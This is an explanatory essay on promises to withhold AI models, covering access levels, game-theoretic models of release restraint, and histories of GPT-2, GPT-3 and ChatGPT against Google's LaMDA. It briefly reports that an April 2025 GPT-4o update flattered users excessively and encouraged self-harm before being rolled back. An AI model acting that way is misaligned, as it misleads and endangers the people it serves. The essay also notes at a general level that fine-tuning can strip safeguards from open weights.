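# Broken agreements not to release powerful AI models: ChatGPT and other cases, and what would make such agreements hold

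## What an agreement not to release a model is, and why it is hard to keep

An agreement not to release an AI model is a promise to keep the model from other people, or to share it only under certain conditions. The promise may come from the developer that built the model or from someone the developer shared it with. People make such promises because models can be misused. For example, a model that finds flaws in software is as useful to an attacker as to the software's owner. The promises are hard to keep because developers compete. OpenAI, the American company that later made ChatGPT, held back the larger versions of its language model GPT-2 in 2019. Other developers have held models back since, and more than once the model, or a close equivalent, got out anyway. People still say that OpenAI broke an agreement not to release when it launched ChatGPT in 2022, while other companies were keeping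 similar chatbots to themselves. That can only be true if there was an agreement, and people use the word for several different things.

### Code, weights and interfaces

A trained model consists of code and weights. The code sets out the model's structure and how it is trained. The weights are the numbers that training produces, often billions of them, and they hold what the model has learned. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes them as the parameters that define a model's behaviour, and stresses how many resources training consumes. Someone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model at once and can alter it, while someone with only the code must first repeat the training.

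Most people use a model only through an interface, which may be a web page or an application programming interface (API), a set of rules that lets one program send requests to another. The model's weights stay on the developer's servers, and users receive only its answers.

Release is therefore a matter of degree. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels of access, based on models announced between 2018 and 2022. At the most closed level, only the developer can use the model, as with Google's image generator Imagen. In a staged release, the developer releases more capable versions over weeks or months and looks for misuse in between. Hosted access lets people use the model through a web page or chat window, as with ChatGPT. API access lets outside programmers build on the model, and sometimes adjust it, while the developer tracks what they do. At the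 last two levels, the developer also gives out the model's weights. A downloadable model comes without some components, typically the training data, while a fully open one comes with everything, as with BLOOM, a multilingual language model from a community of more than 1,000 researchers.

Developers can also restrict a model to approved users. This works fairly well for a hosted model, because the developer can revoke access. Solaiman thought it unreliable for downloaded models, because an approved researcher can pass the file to a colleague without the developer being able to detect it.

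### What a developer can take back

A company can quickly close the interface to a model, as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had to do in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a government order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, and the company announced the same day that it was removing access to two of its models for every user. Access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, as Bove reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

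A developer cannot fully withdraw a model once people have downloaded its weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old one. OpenAI could not recall its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in the same way, since it has more than 3 million downloads a month. Taking down the official copy makes a model harder to get, but the copies on other people's machines keep working.

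Anyone who has the model's weights can also remove its safeguards. They can easily delete a filter that sits outside the model. Refusals that the developer trained into the model last longer, but fine-tuning (further training on new data) gradually removes them, and Casper and colleagues hold that enough of it will undo any model's safeguards. Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models come with "no undo button". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) argues that managing misuse is a shared international interest because the risks cross borders and cannot be reversed.

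When a model is available only through an interface, switching it off stops further use but doesn't fully undo the release. Users keep the answers they have collected, and a competitor can train a weaker model to imitate those answers, a technique that the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls distillation.

### Six kinds of restraint

"Agreement" suggests two parties and a duty, but often there is only one party. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis on how AI researchers share their work, uses a distinction from the legal philosopher Wesley Hohfeld that sorts these cases well. When one person has a right, someone else has a matching duty. A person with only a privilege is free to act, and nobody else has a right to prevent the act. Hohfeld also recognised powers to change existing rights and duties. We can ask who owes what to whom under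 any restraint on release, and who has the power to change it.

| Restraint | Whom it binds, and how | To whom they owe it | Who can end or change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding by one developer | Nobody; the developer has made a decision | Nobody | The developer, at any time |
| Informal norm | Developers who observe a custom without having agreed to it in words | Nobody in law; peers may disapprove | Any developer that stops observing it |
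| Licence | Whoever accepts the terms in return for code or weights | The developer that grants the licence | That developer |
| Promise to a government | The developer, by a public pledge with no legal penalty of its own | The government, and loosely the public | The developer and the government together |
| Company safety framework | The developer, by a policy it has published | The public, and a regulator where a law requires the policy | The developer, by publishing a new version |
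| Government order | The developer, by law | The state | The government or a court |

A developer that decides on its own to withhold a model is free to change its mind and release it. Informal norms are harder to define, but the established norm in AI research favored release. Shevlane, who interviewed members of the field between 2019 and 2021, found that researchers expected one another to publish their software promptly along with their papers.

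Özcan and colleagues doubt that developers can do much to enforce licences, even though these look like the firmest of the private arrangements because they have the form of a contract. They cite the allegation that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes that the licence expressly prohibited. A safety framework usually consists of if-then commitments, in which the developer promises to take certain measures if a model reaches a certain level of ability. Its weakness is that the developer writes the conditions, usually judges whether a model has met them, and can rewrite them.

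Government orders restricting a particular AI model are new. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (Greenberg Traurig, 2026) calls the June directive the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. A request like that is weaker than an order because a company can refuse it without breaching anything, though a company that agrees has made a promise to the government.

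### Breach, and what people mistake for it

A party breaches an agreement when it does something it promised not to do, or fails to do something it promised to do. Several other events look much the same to outsiders.

A leak occurs when weights, code or access spread beyond the people the developer approved. In 2022, Stability AI released a hosted version of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, and planned to publish the weights later. The weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release. Whoever leaked them may well have broken a promise, but Stability AI did not.

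Replication means that somebody builds an equivalent independently. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the example of the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how the bomb works, and each had chosen to keep it secret. Then the staff of a magazine, *The Progressive*, pieced the mechanism together and published it, although none of the four governments had disclosed it.

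An agreement can also end without being broken, if it sets out when it will end. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, which produced guidelines under which the work could resume. It is less clear whether a company has broken its commitment when it rewrites its framework shortly before a launch. The company may comply with the new wording and still let down everyone who relied on the earlier text.

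Finally, the release may come from someone who promised nothing. Özcan and colleagues observed in 2025 that one company can freely publish, after minimal evaluation, the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release openly. A penalty may deter a party from breaching the agreement, but neither penalties nor better security would stop a competitor that never signed it.

### The unilateralist's curse

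Restraint can fail even if every developer is honest and wants only what is best for the world. Bostrom and colleagues call the mechanism the unilateralist's curse. Suppose that N actors are each able to release something, and that releasing it would in fact do more harm than good. Each actor estimates the value of the release, and each estimate contains a random error, independent of the others. Let p be the probability that a given actor's error is large enough to make the release look good. One actor refrains with probability 1 − p, and all of them refrain with probability (1 − p)^N. The probability that at least one releases is therefore

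1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each developer is right 95% of the time (p = 0.05) and there are 20 developers (N = 20), the probability of the harmful release is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. With five developers it would be about 23%, and with fifty about 92%.

Nobody in this model is biased, since each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. But the group acts on its most optimistic estimate, when the average of all twenty would have been close to the right answer. Similarly, the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who overestimated the prize. The problem is worse when the action can't be undone. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia in 1859, and it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, who thought that a few could do little harm. Likewise, once one developer has released a model's weights openly, the other nineteen can't undo the release, however sound their judgement.

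The same arithmetic makes an agreement harder to reach in the first place. Bostrom and colleagues note that the curse also applies when any one actor can spoil a joint effort, such as a treaty that needs every signature. If each of twenty developers independently has a 5% chance of declining to join, a pact that requires all of them fails 64% of the time.

The 64% figure assumes that developers judge independently, but real developers read the same papers and run similar tests. If they all judged exactly alike, the probability would drop to 5% however many there were. Estimating the cases in between requires a model of the correlation. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) uses a simple one, in which each judgement mixes a shared random component with a private one. Applied to twenty developers who are each wrong 5% of the time, it still gives about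 a 50% chance of at least one release when the underlying correlation is 0.2, and about 34% when it is 0.5.

When developers' judgments are correlated because they share a blind spot, a lone defector is less likely, but all of them are more likely to be wrong at once. The same paper considers panels of 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If they judge independently, all 14 are wrong together about five times in 100 million. In simulations with a correlation of 0.5, this happened about 1.5 times in 100.

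A different objection is that the actors in the model are naive. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, argues this using a result from the theory of juries. An actor's choice to release matters only if all the others stay silent. If they are silent because they judged the release harmful, their silence is evidence that should outweigh the actor's own favourable impression. But if everybody reasons this way and stays silent whatever they think, the silence carries no information, and it makes sense for each actor to trust their own impression after all. The solution is for actors with a favourable impression to release only some of the time. For 15 actors whose impressions are right 75% of the time, the essay's figure is about 15%.

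On those numbers, cleverness lowers the chance of a harmful release from about 99% to about 43%, but the group misses a beneficial release about 18% of the time. A binding majority vote among the same 15 would go wrong less than 2% of the time, which is the main argument for an agreement. Bostrom and colleagues sum up the attitude an agreement requires as "comply in action, defy in thought". They also note that this stops working if developers defer to national laws that differ, because the country with the most optimistic view of the release then decides for everyone.

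Lone actors may not always be right to defer to the group. Bostrom and colleagues concede that a good deal of progress came from mavericks, and that Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote among colleagues with the same security clearance. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, adds that society often copes without anyone reasoning well about the curse. For example, a researcher who is too hopeful about a drug does little damage, because later trials exist to catch the mistake. Armstrong thought the curse mattered most for rare disasters, weakly regulated fields and new technologies, and said future AI was all three. His worry applies closely to open weights, because there is no later stage at which anyone could stop them.

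### The release game

Companies with investors do not act purely for the common good. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) mentions self-interest only in a footnote, but a small game shows what it adds to the problem. Two developers, A and B, each choose whether to withhold a model or release it. The numbers are invented payoffs, with A's listed first.

| | B withholds | B releases |
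|---|---|---|
| A withholds | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A releases | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Releasing gets A 4 instead of 3 if B withholds, and 1 instead of 0 if B releases. The same is true for B, so both release and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both withheld. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a promise alone does not change the payoffs.

Repetition can. Suppose the developers face the same choice with every new generation of models, and that each values the next round at δ times the present one. This discount factor, between 0 and 1, covers impatience and also the chance that there will be no next round. Let both follow a simple rule: withhold as long as the other does, and after any release, release for ever. A developer that keeps withholding earns

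3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

One that releases now takes 4 and then gets 1 in every later round:

4 + δ + δ² + … = 4 + δ/(1 − δ).

Withholding is at least as good as releasing if 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 4 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 4 − 3δ, so δ must be at least (4 − 3)/(4 − 1) = 1/3. This condition is easy to meet, since a developer can keep its word even if it cares only a third as much about the next round as about this one.

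If the first mover's prize is 20 instead of 4, because the first product of its kind captures the market, the condition becomes δ ≥ (20 − 3)/(20 − 1) = 17/19, or about 0.89. A developer that sees a one-in-five chance of the race ending before the next round has a δ of at most 0.8, so it releases its model. Penalties for releasing would lower the required δ by making the prize smaller.

A high enough δ makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. Both developers releasing in every round is a stable outcome at any discount factor, so each will hold back only if it expects the other to do the same. The rule also assumes that each developer learns promptly of the other's release, which is easy with a public launch and much harder with a private deal. With a prize of 20, the two developers together earn more when one of them releases (20) than when both withhold (6). They would then gain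 by taking turns or splitting the proceeds, and restraint would have to be justified by the interests of people outside the game.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) describes the usual remedy, a commitment device, which either changes the incentives (with a penalty, for instance) or removes an option altogether. The most common device that one party can use alone is an action that is hard to reverse. A developer can commit itself to openness this way by publishing a model's weights, but it cannot commit itself to restraint by withholding them, because it still has the weights and can publish them later.

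Real developers have more options than the game's two moves. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, model a laboratory that decides when the defenders and the attackers of computer systems each get a new model. Attackers need only a working exploit, while defenders must write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for people to install it, so giving both sides the model at once leaves the attackers ahead. An embargo keeps both sides on the previous generation. In their calculations, giving defenders a head start is better for both the defenders and the laboratory, even after counting the laboratory's losses from the delay. The estimates of ability used in these calculations are uncertain because they came from a panel of language models. Still, a developer gives up much less by holding a model back from the public for a few weeks than by holding it back for good, which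 should make the promise easier to keep. As Landolt and colleagues read them, the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind determine whether to deploy a model but do not specify the order or timing of access.

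## GPT-2 in 2019: a withheld model that others rebuilt

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but, unusually for the time, declined to publish the full version. It released that version nine months later, after two master's students had put their own replica online. People still cite the case when a developer withholds a model, as the press did in 2026 when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview.

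### What OpenAI held back

GPT-2 predicts the next word of a text, and can continue a passage for a page or more by doing this repeatedly. OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it wrote a reasonable passage about half the time on familiar topics such as Brexit. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. It published a paper and a version less than a tenth the size of the largest, but withheld the training data, the training code and the larger versions' weights.

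OpenAI acknowledged that other researchers could rebuild GPT-2 and publish it. It hoped that withholding the model would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to talk. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and was not sure it was right. Its only definite public commitment was to discuss the strategy again in six months.

OpenAI withheld GPT-2 partly to get researchers used to holding things back before it mattered, since staff expected much riskier models within about five years. A senior member of OpenAI told Shevlane that people had urged the company not to release the model before the American elections of November 2018, but he also called the decision symbolic. Staff were also in a hurry because they expected similar models to be published soon in the usual way. In January 2019, Google researchers had described a related design and listed realistic long articles among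 its exciting uses.

According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI began using the term "staged release" in May 2019, when it revised its position on withholding the full model.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters of the version released | What else OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | Published the paper |
| May | 355 million | Began sharing the two largest versions with selected partners |
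| 20 August | 774 million | Published a report and a model contract for sharing unreleased models |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Published a detector for GPT-2's text |

(These are the counts OpenAI used from August. It had earlier given the three smaller versions as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

### Who had promised what

Research groups at four institutions (Cornell, the Middlebury Institute, Oregon and Texas at Austin) studied the unreleased model after promising OpenAI not to pass it on or use it for anything else. Others made the copies that undercut OpenAI. The small public version carried a standard open-source licence with an added line asking users to behave responsibly. Shevlane doubted that this line created a legal duty and knew of no attempt to enforce it.

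Other groups had no obligation to follow OpenAI, but several also limited what they released. Hugging Face, a company known for open-source AI, trained its own version and said it would release nothing larger than OpenAI had. One employee told Shevlane that releasing a larger model would have been unfair because the company had borrowed so much from GPT-2. AI21 Labs in Israel thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger but followed its release schedule out of respect for colleagues. The chipmaker NVIDIA trained a model of 8.3 billion parameters and published the code but withheld the weights. A member of OpenAI attributed that decision to fear of bad press.

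A team at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built Grover, a model similar to GPT-2 that was designed to write fake news so that researchers could learn to detect it. The team didn't post the largest version online, but emailed it to researchers who asked, after doing little more than googling their names. It also published the training code, which mattered more than sharing the model.

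### The student who changed his mind

Connor Leahy was an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich who had never worked with this kind of model. In June 2019, in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (Leahy, 2019), he announced that he had rebuilt the largest GPT-2. He said he would publish it on 1 July "if, and only if, no one shows me a convincing reason not to". He had spent about 200 hours and 600 to 800 euros on the project. Google gave him the main computing power through a free programme for researchers, and he valued it at about $43,000.

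Leahy distrusted authority and saw OpenAI as a big organisation hoarding information. He also told Shevlane that the secrecy had made GPT-2 more tempting to copy. When he emailed OpenAI, Jack Clark, who ran its policy team, and some of GPT-2's developers were on a call with him by the next day. Clark described possible misuses in more detail than OpenAI had published, citing Russian disinformation during the annexation of Crimea. Leahy came away more worried about the model but still inclined to release his copy.

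Leahy then spoke to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that studies how to make superintelligent AI safe. Shlegeris thought that releasing GPT-2 would do little direct harm, but he worried about the precedent. He believed that later systems would be far more dangerous and that their developers would need to feel free to take their time. In his view, OpenAI was trying to establish that custom, and Leahy risked becoming famous as the first person to break it. Leahy, who already admired the institute's work, changed his mind at once. He had set out his case for release on Towards Data Science on 6 June, and he withdrew it there on 13 June.

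By then he had also learned that his copy was poor. The usual measure is perplexity, roughly the number of words that remain likely at each step, so lower is better. *Addendum* (Leahy, 2019) reports a perplexity of 43.8 on a set of Wikipedia articles, against 18.7 for GPT-2, and 109 on a test of predicting a passage's last word, against 8.6. He doubted that his copy was as dangerous as the small model OpenAI had already released. He still withheld it, because someone might use it to build a better one sooner and because releasing it would have undermined his message. His decision therefore kept little of value from anyone, but it preserved the custom of withholding such models for another ten weeks.

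### OpenGPT-2

On 20 August OpenAI reported that it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that nobody had yet publicly released a full-size model. It concluded that coordination was "difficult, but possible". Two days later Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University, released a full-size model. One group was enough to end the restraint, as the unilateralist's curse would predict.

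Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues describe in *OpenGPT-2* (2019) how they rebuilt GPT-2. They started from Grover's published code and changed its training objective to match GPT-2's. OpenAI had not released its training data but had said that it came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, so the students collected such pages themselves. They removed duplicates, Wikipedia articles, text in other languages and very short documents, and trained the model on the rest. It scored similarly to the original on most tests. Shevlane places it between OpenAI's largest and second-largest versions.

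They estimated the cost of training at about $50,000 in cloud computing, which Google again provided free. The whole project used about $500,000 worth because they trained ten models, and the first turned out to be the best. Gokaslan told Shevlane that someone willing to wait more than a month could train one for under $10,000.

The two students who copied GPT-2 gave two reasons for publishing their model. First, delaying a release protects people only if the model is hard to copy, and they had copied GPT-2 with no experience of language modelling, so many others could too. Second, large language models were the best available tool for spotting machine-written text, so publishing one would help defenders. AVID's *GPT-2 Model Replication* (2023), an entry in a public database of AI failures, makes a similar point to the first, treating the project as proof that a bad actor with enough skill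 and computing power could have done the same.

The first part is convincing about skill but less so about money. Gokaslan and Cohen had a sponsor, which a spammer would probably have lacked. Google's programme had a commercial reason to help, since papers built on its chips attract customers, though the programme's head asked the students to release the model quietly. A model that an attacker could build for $10,000 or $50,000 is still less accessible than one anybody can download for free. Shevlane estimates that OpenAI's policy delayed a free download by four to seven months.

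The second part depends on how good detectors are. OpenAI put its own detector's accuracy at about 95% for text from the full model, and thought a working system would need 99.9% or more. Suppose a website has a million posts, 10,000 of them written by machines, and a detector judges 95% of each kind correctly. It catches 9,500 machine-written posts but also flags 49,500 written by people, so more than four in five of the posts it flags are false positives. Releasing the model may well have helped researchers improve detectors, but it did not give websites a defence they could use straight away.

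### Why persuasion worked once

Leahy gave more than three weeks' notice and asked for objections, so someone had time to find the argument that would persuade him. Gokaslan and Cohen announced their model only when they released it. They had written to some of GPT-2's authors with technical questions but received no reply, and they never discussed the release with OpenAI's policy team, so hardly anyone tried to persuade them to withhold the model. They also had more to lose by withholding it, because they had wanted to study GPT-2, had not been given access, and wanted an open version that researchers could compare with later models.

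Salesforce, a business software company, was harder to persuade. In September 2019 its researchers released CTRL, a model of 1.6 billion parameters. Users could steer it more easily than GPT-2, for example to write in the style of a Reddit forum on conspiracy theories. The researchers argued that scientists cannot be expected to regulate themselves. They did not approach OpenAI's policy team, but they did consult the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies and civil society groups. The Partnership's staff gave them questions to consider and did not recommend release.

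Shevlane's 42 interviews help explain why OpenAI had so few shared beliefs to appeal to. Many researchers regarded a trained model as knowledge, and knowledge as nearly always good. Others accepted that models could do harm but thought governments should deal with it, or that holding back was pointless because somebody else would publish. One professor pointed out that you can stab someone in the eye with a pen. The interviews show the range of opinion better than how common each view was, but they fit what happened. Companies followed OpenAI more often than universities did, which Shevlane suggests is partly because a company can stop its employees from publishing. A university department has little such power, and nearly 500 organisations had papers at one large AI conference in 2020.

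### Misuse, and the charge of publicity

When OpenAI released the full model in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but had found no code for this or actual cases of it. Its partners' results were mixed. In a Cornell study, people rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the version already public, which suggested that releasing the full model would add little danger. The Middlebury researchers, however, had fine-tuned GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadism.

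It is still unclear whether the delay did any good. A copy of the full model had been public for less than eleven weeks when OpenAI released its own, and OpenAI admitted that it could not know of every threat. Its announcement presented the release as the last step of the original plan, but a senior employee conceded to Shevlane that the copies in circulation had contributed to the decision. Either way, OpenAI broke no promise, because it had never said it would keep the model private permanently.

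Many researchers thought the episode was a bid for attention. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, reported that academics in the field were mostly hostile and saw media hype as the only reason for the secrecy. In tweets that Packt Hub collected, Anima Anandkumar accused OpenAI of spreading fear and obstructing science, and Mark Riedl complained that withholding the model made it look more impressive while preventing anyone from replicating it. OpenAI had briefed journalists before it briefed other scientists, and it was raising money that year.

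The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision. It argued that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth, so developers had to consider misuse before they released anything. Shevlane adds that any developer would have faced the same suspicion, because to justify withholding a model it has to claim that the model can do something new and powerful, which is also how scientists claim credit. OpenAI's staff did want publicity, at least for the question of what researchers should publish. That doesn't mean they invented the danger, although their warning seems to have been early. In a retrospective essay discussed in Willison's *GPT-2 five years later* (2024), Clark compared forecasting AI risks to trading, where you can be right about what will happen and still get the timing wrong.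 By 2024, anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for about $20.

### GPT-3 behind an interface

OpenAI handled its next model, GPT-3, differently. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI published the paper in May 2020 without announcing it on its blog, and a senior employee told Shevlane that they had deliberately made the paper big and dull. In June, OpenAI began offering access to the model through an API, its first commercial product.

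GPT-3 ran on OpenAI's servers, so the company could read what customers sent and received, and could cut off anyone who broke its rules. The rules banned political uses and automatic posting to social media, among other things. Developers needed OpenAI's approval before launching a product built on GPT-3. Researchers could study the model without having a copy, so one of the reasons people had rebuilt GPT-2 no longer applied.

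GPT-3's size also made it hard to copy. Leahy had come to believe that researchers needed to study such models closely, so he co-founded EleutherAI, a volunteer group that set out to build an open equivalent. Google could not spare enough chips for a model that large, and a global chip shortage then delayed the group's next supplier. In February 2022, about two years after OpenAI trained GPT-3, EleutherAI's best model was still only about a ninth as large.

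The interface also changed the incentives, because OpenAI could now sell access to GPT-3 while keeping the weights. Withholding the model altogether would have meant giving up that income. Two competitors, Cohere and AI21 Labs, soon sold access to their own models under similar rules. But OpenAI set the limits on who could use GPT-3 and could loosen them. It started with a waiting list, and by early 2022 anyone in an approved country could sign up.

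## ChatGPT and the chatbots that other companies held back, 2021 to 2023

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free website where anyone could talk to a language model. Google had a similar chatbot, LaMDA, that few people outside the company had used. Anthropic had trained an early version of Claude that spring and kept it for research. The idea that OpenAI broke an agreement by going first comes largely from interviews and articles published in 2023, and the best-known of them do not identify an agreement.

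### The agreement that people remember

Mo Gawdat was chief business officer of Google X, Google's laboratory for experimental projects, and later wrote a book about the dangers of AI. On 1 June 2023 he said on the podcast The Diary of a CEO, in the episode *Ex-Google Officer Finally Speaks Out On The Dangers Of AI!*, "We always said, don't put them on the open internet." He said that developers should not have put AI systems on the open internet, taught them to code or had AI agents work with them until the developers could be certain that the systems had people's interests in mind. The podcast released the passage again in May 2025, in an episode that Podcasts Distilled's *Most Replayed Moment* (2025) summarises.

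Gawdat gave a fuller version in another podcast interview, Young and Profiting's *Mo Gawdat*. He said that "everyone I know" had been happy with any AI research that stayed in the laboratory, but thought there were three boundaries nobody should cross. He compared releasing a chatbot to selling a medicine, which a regulator must first approve as safe.

Gawdat names no document, date or signatory in either interview. He also left Google around the end of 2017, before GPT-2 existed, so he is a poor witness to what AI companies had promised each other by 2022. He seems to be describing a view that he and his colleagues shared.

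The physicist Max Tegmark published a similar list that April in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (2023). Tegmark runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology. His list has four items: don't teach powerful AI to code, don't connect it to the internet, don't give it a public API and don't start an arms race. He called the list "conventional past wisdom", which is much weaker than calling it an agreement. But he also accused the industry of "violating all of these rules", and a reader could easily take that to mean that the industry had accepted them.

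In *Connecting AI to the internet is a big mistake*, part of an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Tegmark credited some of these rules to AI safety researchers, who had warned for years against teaching an AI to code or connecting it to the internet. He also retold a joke by one of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky. People used to tell Yudkowsky that his fears were silly because developers with a really strong AI would keep it in a box and never connect it to the internet, but the developers then made a chatbot. On this account, the rule about the internet was partly a prediction that developers would behave sensibly. That prediction was wrong, but this doesn't show that the developers broke an agreement.

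Gawdat's rule about the internet also differs from Tegmark's. Gawdat objects to letting the public use the AI, while Tegmark objects to letting the AI use the internet, where it could learn to manipulate people. ChatGPT could not browse the web when OpenAI launched it, so the launch went against Gawdat's rule but not Tegmark's. By then, developers had already gone against most of the rules on the two lists.

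| Rule | Whose list | An early case of somebody doing it |
|---|---|---|
| Don't teach it to code | Gawdat and Tegmark | GitHub's programming assistant Copilot, built on an OpenAI model, in 2021 |
| Don't let the public use it online | Gawdat | Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3, in August 2022 |
| Don't connect it to the internet | Tegmark | OpenAI's WebGPT, a research model that searched the web, in 2021 |
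| Don't give it a public API | Tegmark | OpenAI's GPT-3, in 2020 |
| Don't have AI agents direct it | Gawdat | Auto-GPT, an independent programmer's project, in March 2023 |
| Don't start an arms race | Tegmark | No single date |

It isn't clear that the rules covered ChatGPT. Tegmark wrote his list for powerful AI and meant it to prevent an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better AI systems faster than people can follow. OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023, and in the Fridman interview Tegmark called even that a baby technology.

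Two real documents come closer to an agreement. In 2017 Tegmark's institute published the *Asilomar AI Principles*, which many leading researchers endorsed, including Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's laboratory DeepMind. One of the 23 principles says developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, but none says they should keep a chatbot from the public. The *OpenAI Charter* (2018) contains a definite promise that OpenAI would stop competing with another safety-conscious project, and help it instead, if that project came close to building AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Nobody was that close in November 2022, so the launch of ChatGPT did not break this promise either.

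### Meena and LaMDA

Google had an impressive chatbot almost three years before ChatGPT. In January 2020, *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* (Adiwardana and Luong, 2020) introduced Meena, which could talk about nearly any subject, when most chatbots could handle only one. Google's researchers scored chatbots on how often their replies made sense and were specific to the conversation. Meena scored 79%, against 56% for Mitsuku, which had won a well-known chatbot prize four years running, and 86% for people. MIT Technology Review's *Google says its new chatbot Meena is the best in the world* reported that Google would not offer a public demo until it had vetted the model for safety and bias. The magazine thought this wise, because Microsoft's chatbot Tay had started posting racist abuse within hours of going on Twitter in 2016.

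The team that built Meena wanted to release it, if only in the limited way that OpenAI had released GPT-2. According to *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a 2023 Fox Business report based largely on accounts from current and former employees, Google's leaders refused. They said that the chatbot did not meet the company's AI principles on safety and fairness. Google had published these principles in 2018, after employees protested against its work on a military drone project. The principles included a promise to build and test AI systems for safety, but they didn't say that Google would keep chatbots private.

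Daniel De Freitas had started Meena as a side project, and Noam Shazeer had helped invent the design behind nearly all large language models. They gave Meena more data and computing power, and the team renamed it LaMDA. They pressed Google to give outside researchers access, to build the chatbot into Google Assistant, which had more than 500 million monthly users, and later to offer a public demo. Google ran some experiments with Assistant but never opened the chatbot to the public in the way they wanted. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, personally asked the two to stay but did not promise a release. They left in late 2021 and founded Character Technologies, which opened its own chatbots to the public in 2022, before ChatGPT.

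The public saw little of LaMDA. At Google's annual conference in May 2021, Pichai played two recorded conversations of it answering as the dwarf planet Pluto and as a paper aeroplane. A year later Google announced AI Test Kitchen, an app that let people try LaMDA in a few restricted settings. Blake Lemoine, an engineer, told reporters that Google had considered a fuller release at the 2022 conference but dropped the idea when his belief that LaMDA was sentient caused a row inside the company. Google fired him that year after he published his conversations with LaMDA.

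### Why Google waited

People who worked at Google have explained its caution in different ways. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, resigned in 2023 after ten years there so he could speak freely about the risks. Fortune (2023) reported that he called Google a "proper steward" of the technology until 2022, and thought it was now racing because Microsoft had added a chatbot to its search engine.

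Google's managers talked more about the company's reputation. At a staff meeting in December 2022, employees asked whether Google had missed its chance. According to Newsio (2022), Jeff Dean, the head of AI, told the meeting that Google faced much more "reputational risk" than a start-up and was therefore moving "more conservatively". Gizmodo took the worry to be that people who saw a Google chatbot spread hateful falsehoods might also trust Google's other products less.

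Former staff say money was another reason Google held back its chatbot. Search advertising brought in most of the nearly $283 billion in revenue that Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported for 2022, and a chatbot that answers questions directly gives people less reason to click on links. Fox Business reported that executives worried about this as well as about Google's reputation. According to ITC.ua, Mustafa Suleyman, who had worked on LaMDA and later ran Microsoft's AI division, recalled that about half the people at Google were eager to launch, while the rest worried about safety and the search business.

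Pichai gave another explanation in April 2026, on the podcast Cheeky Pint. He described LaMDA as an early version of ChatGPT, and said the version he saw was "a lot more toxic" and Google couldn't possibly have released it. Google did not yet have a version that had fully gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to produce the kind they prefer. He also thought years of running a search engine had given Google a higher standard for what was good enough. The Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026) presented the delay as a deliberate strategy, but Pichai made the more modest claim that Google was still working out how to release the product.

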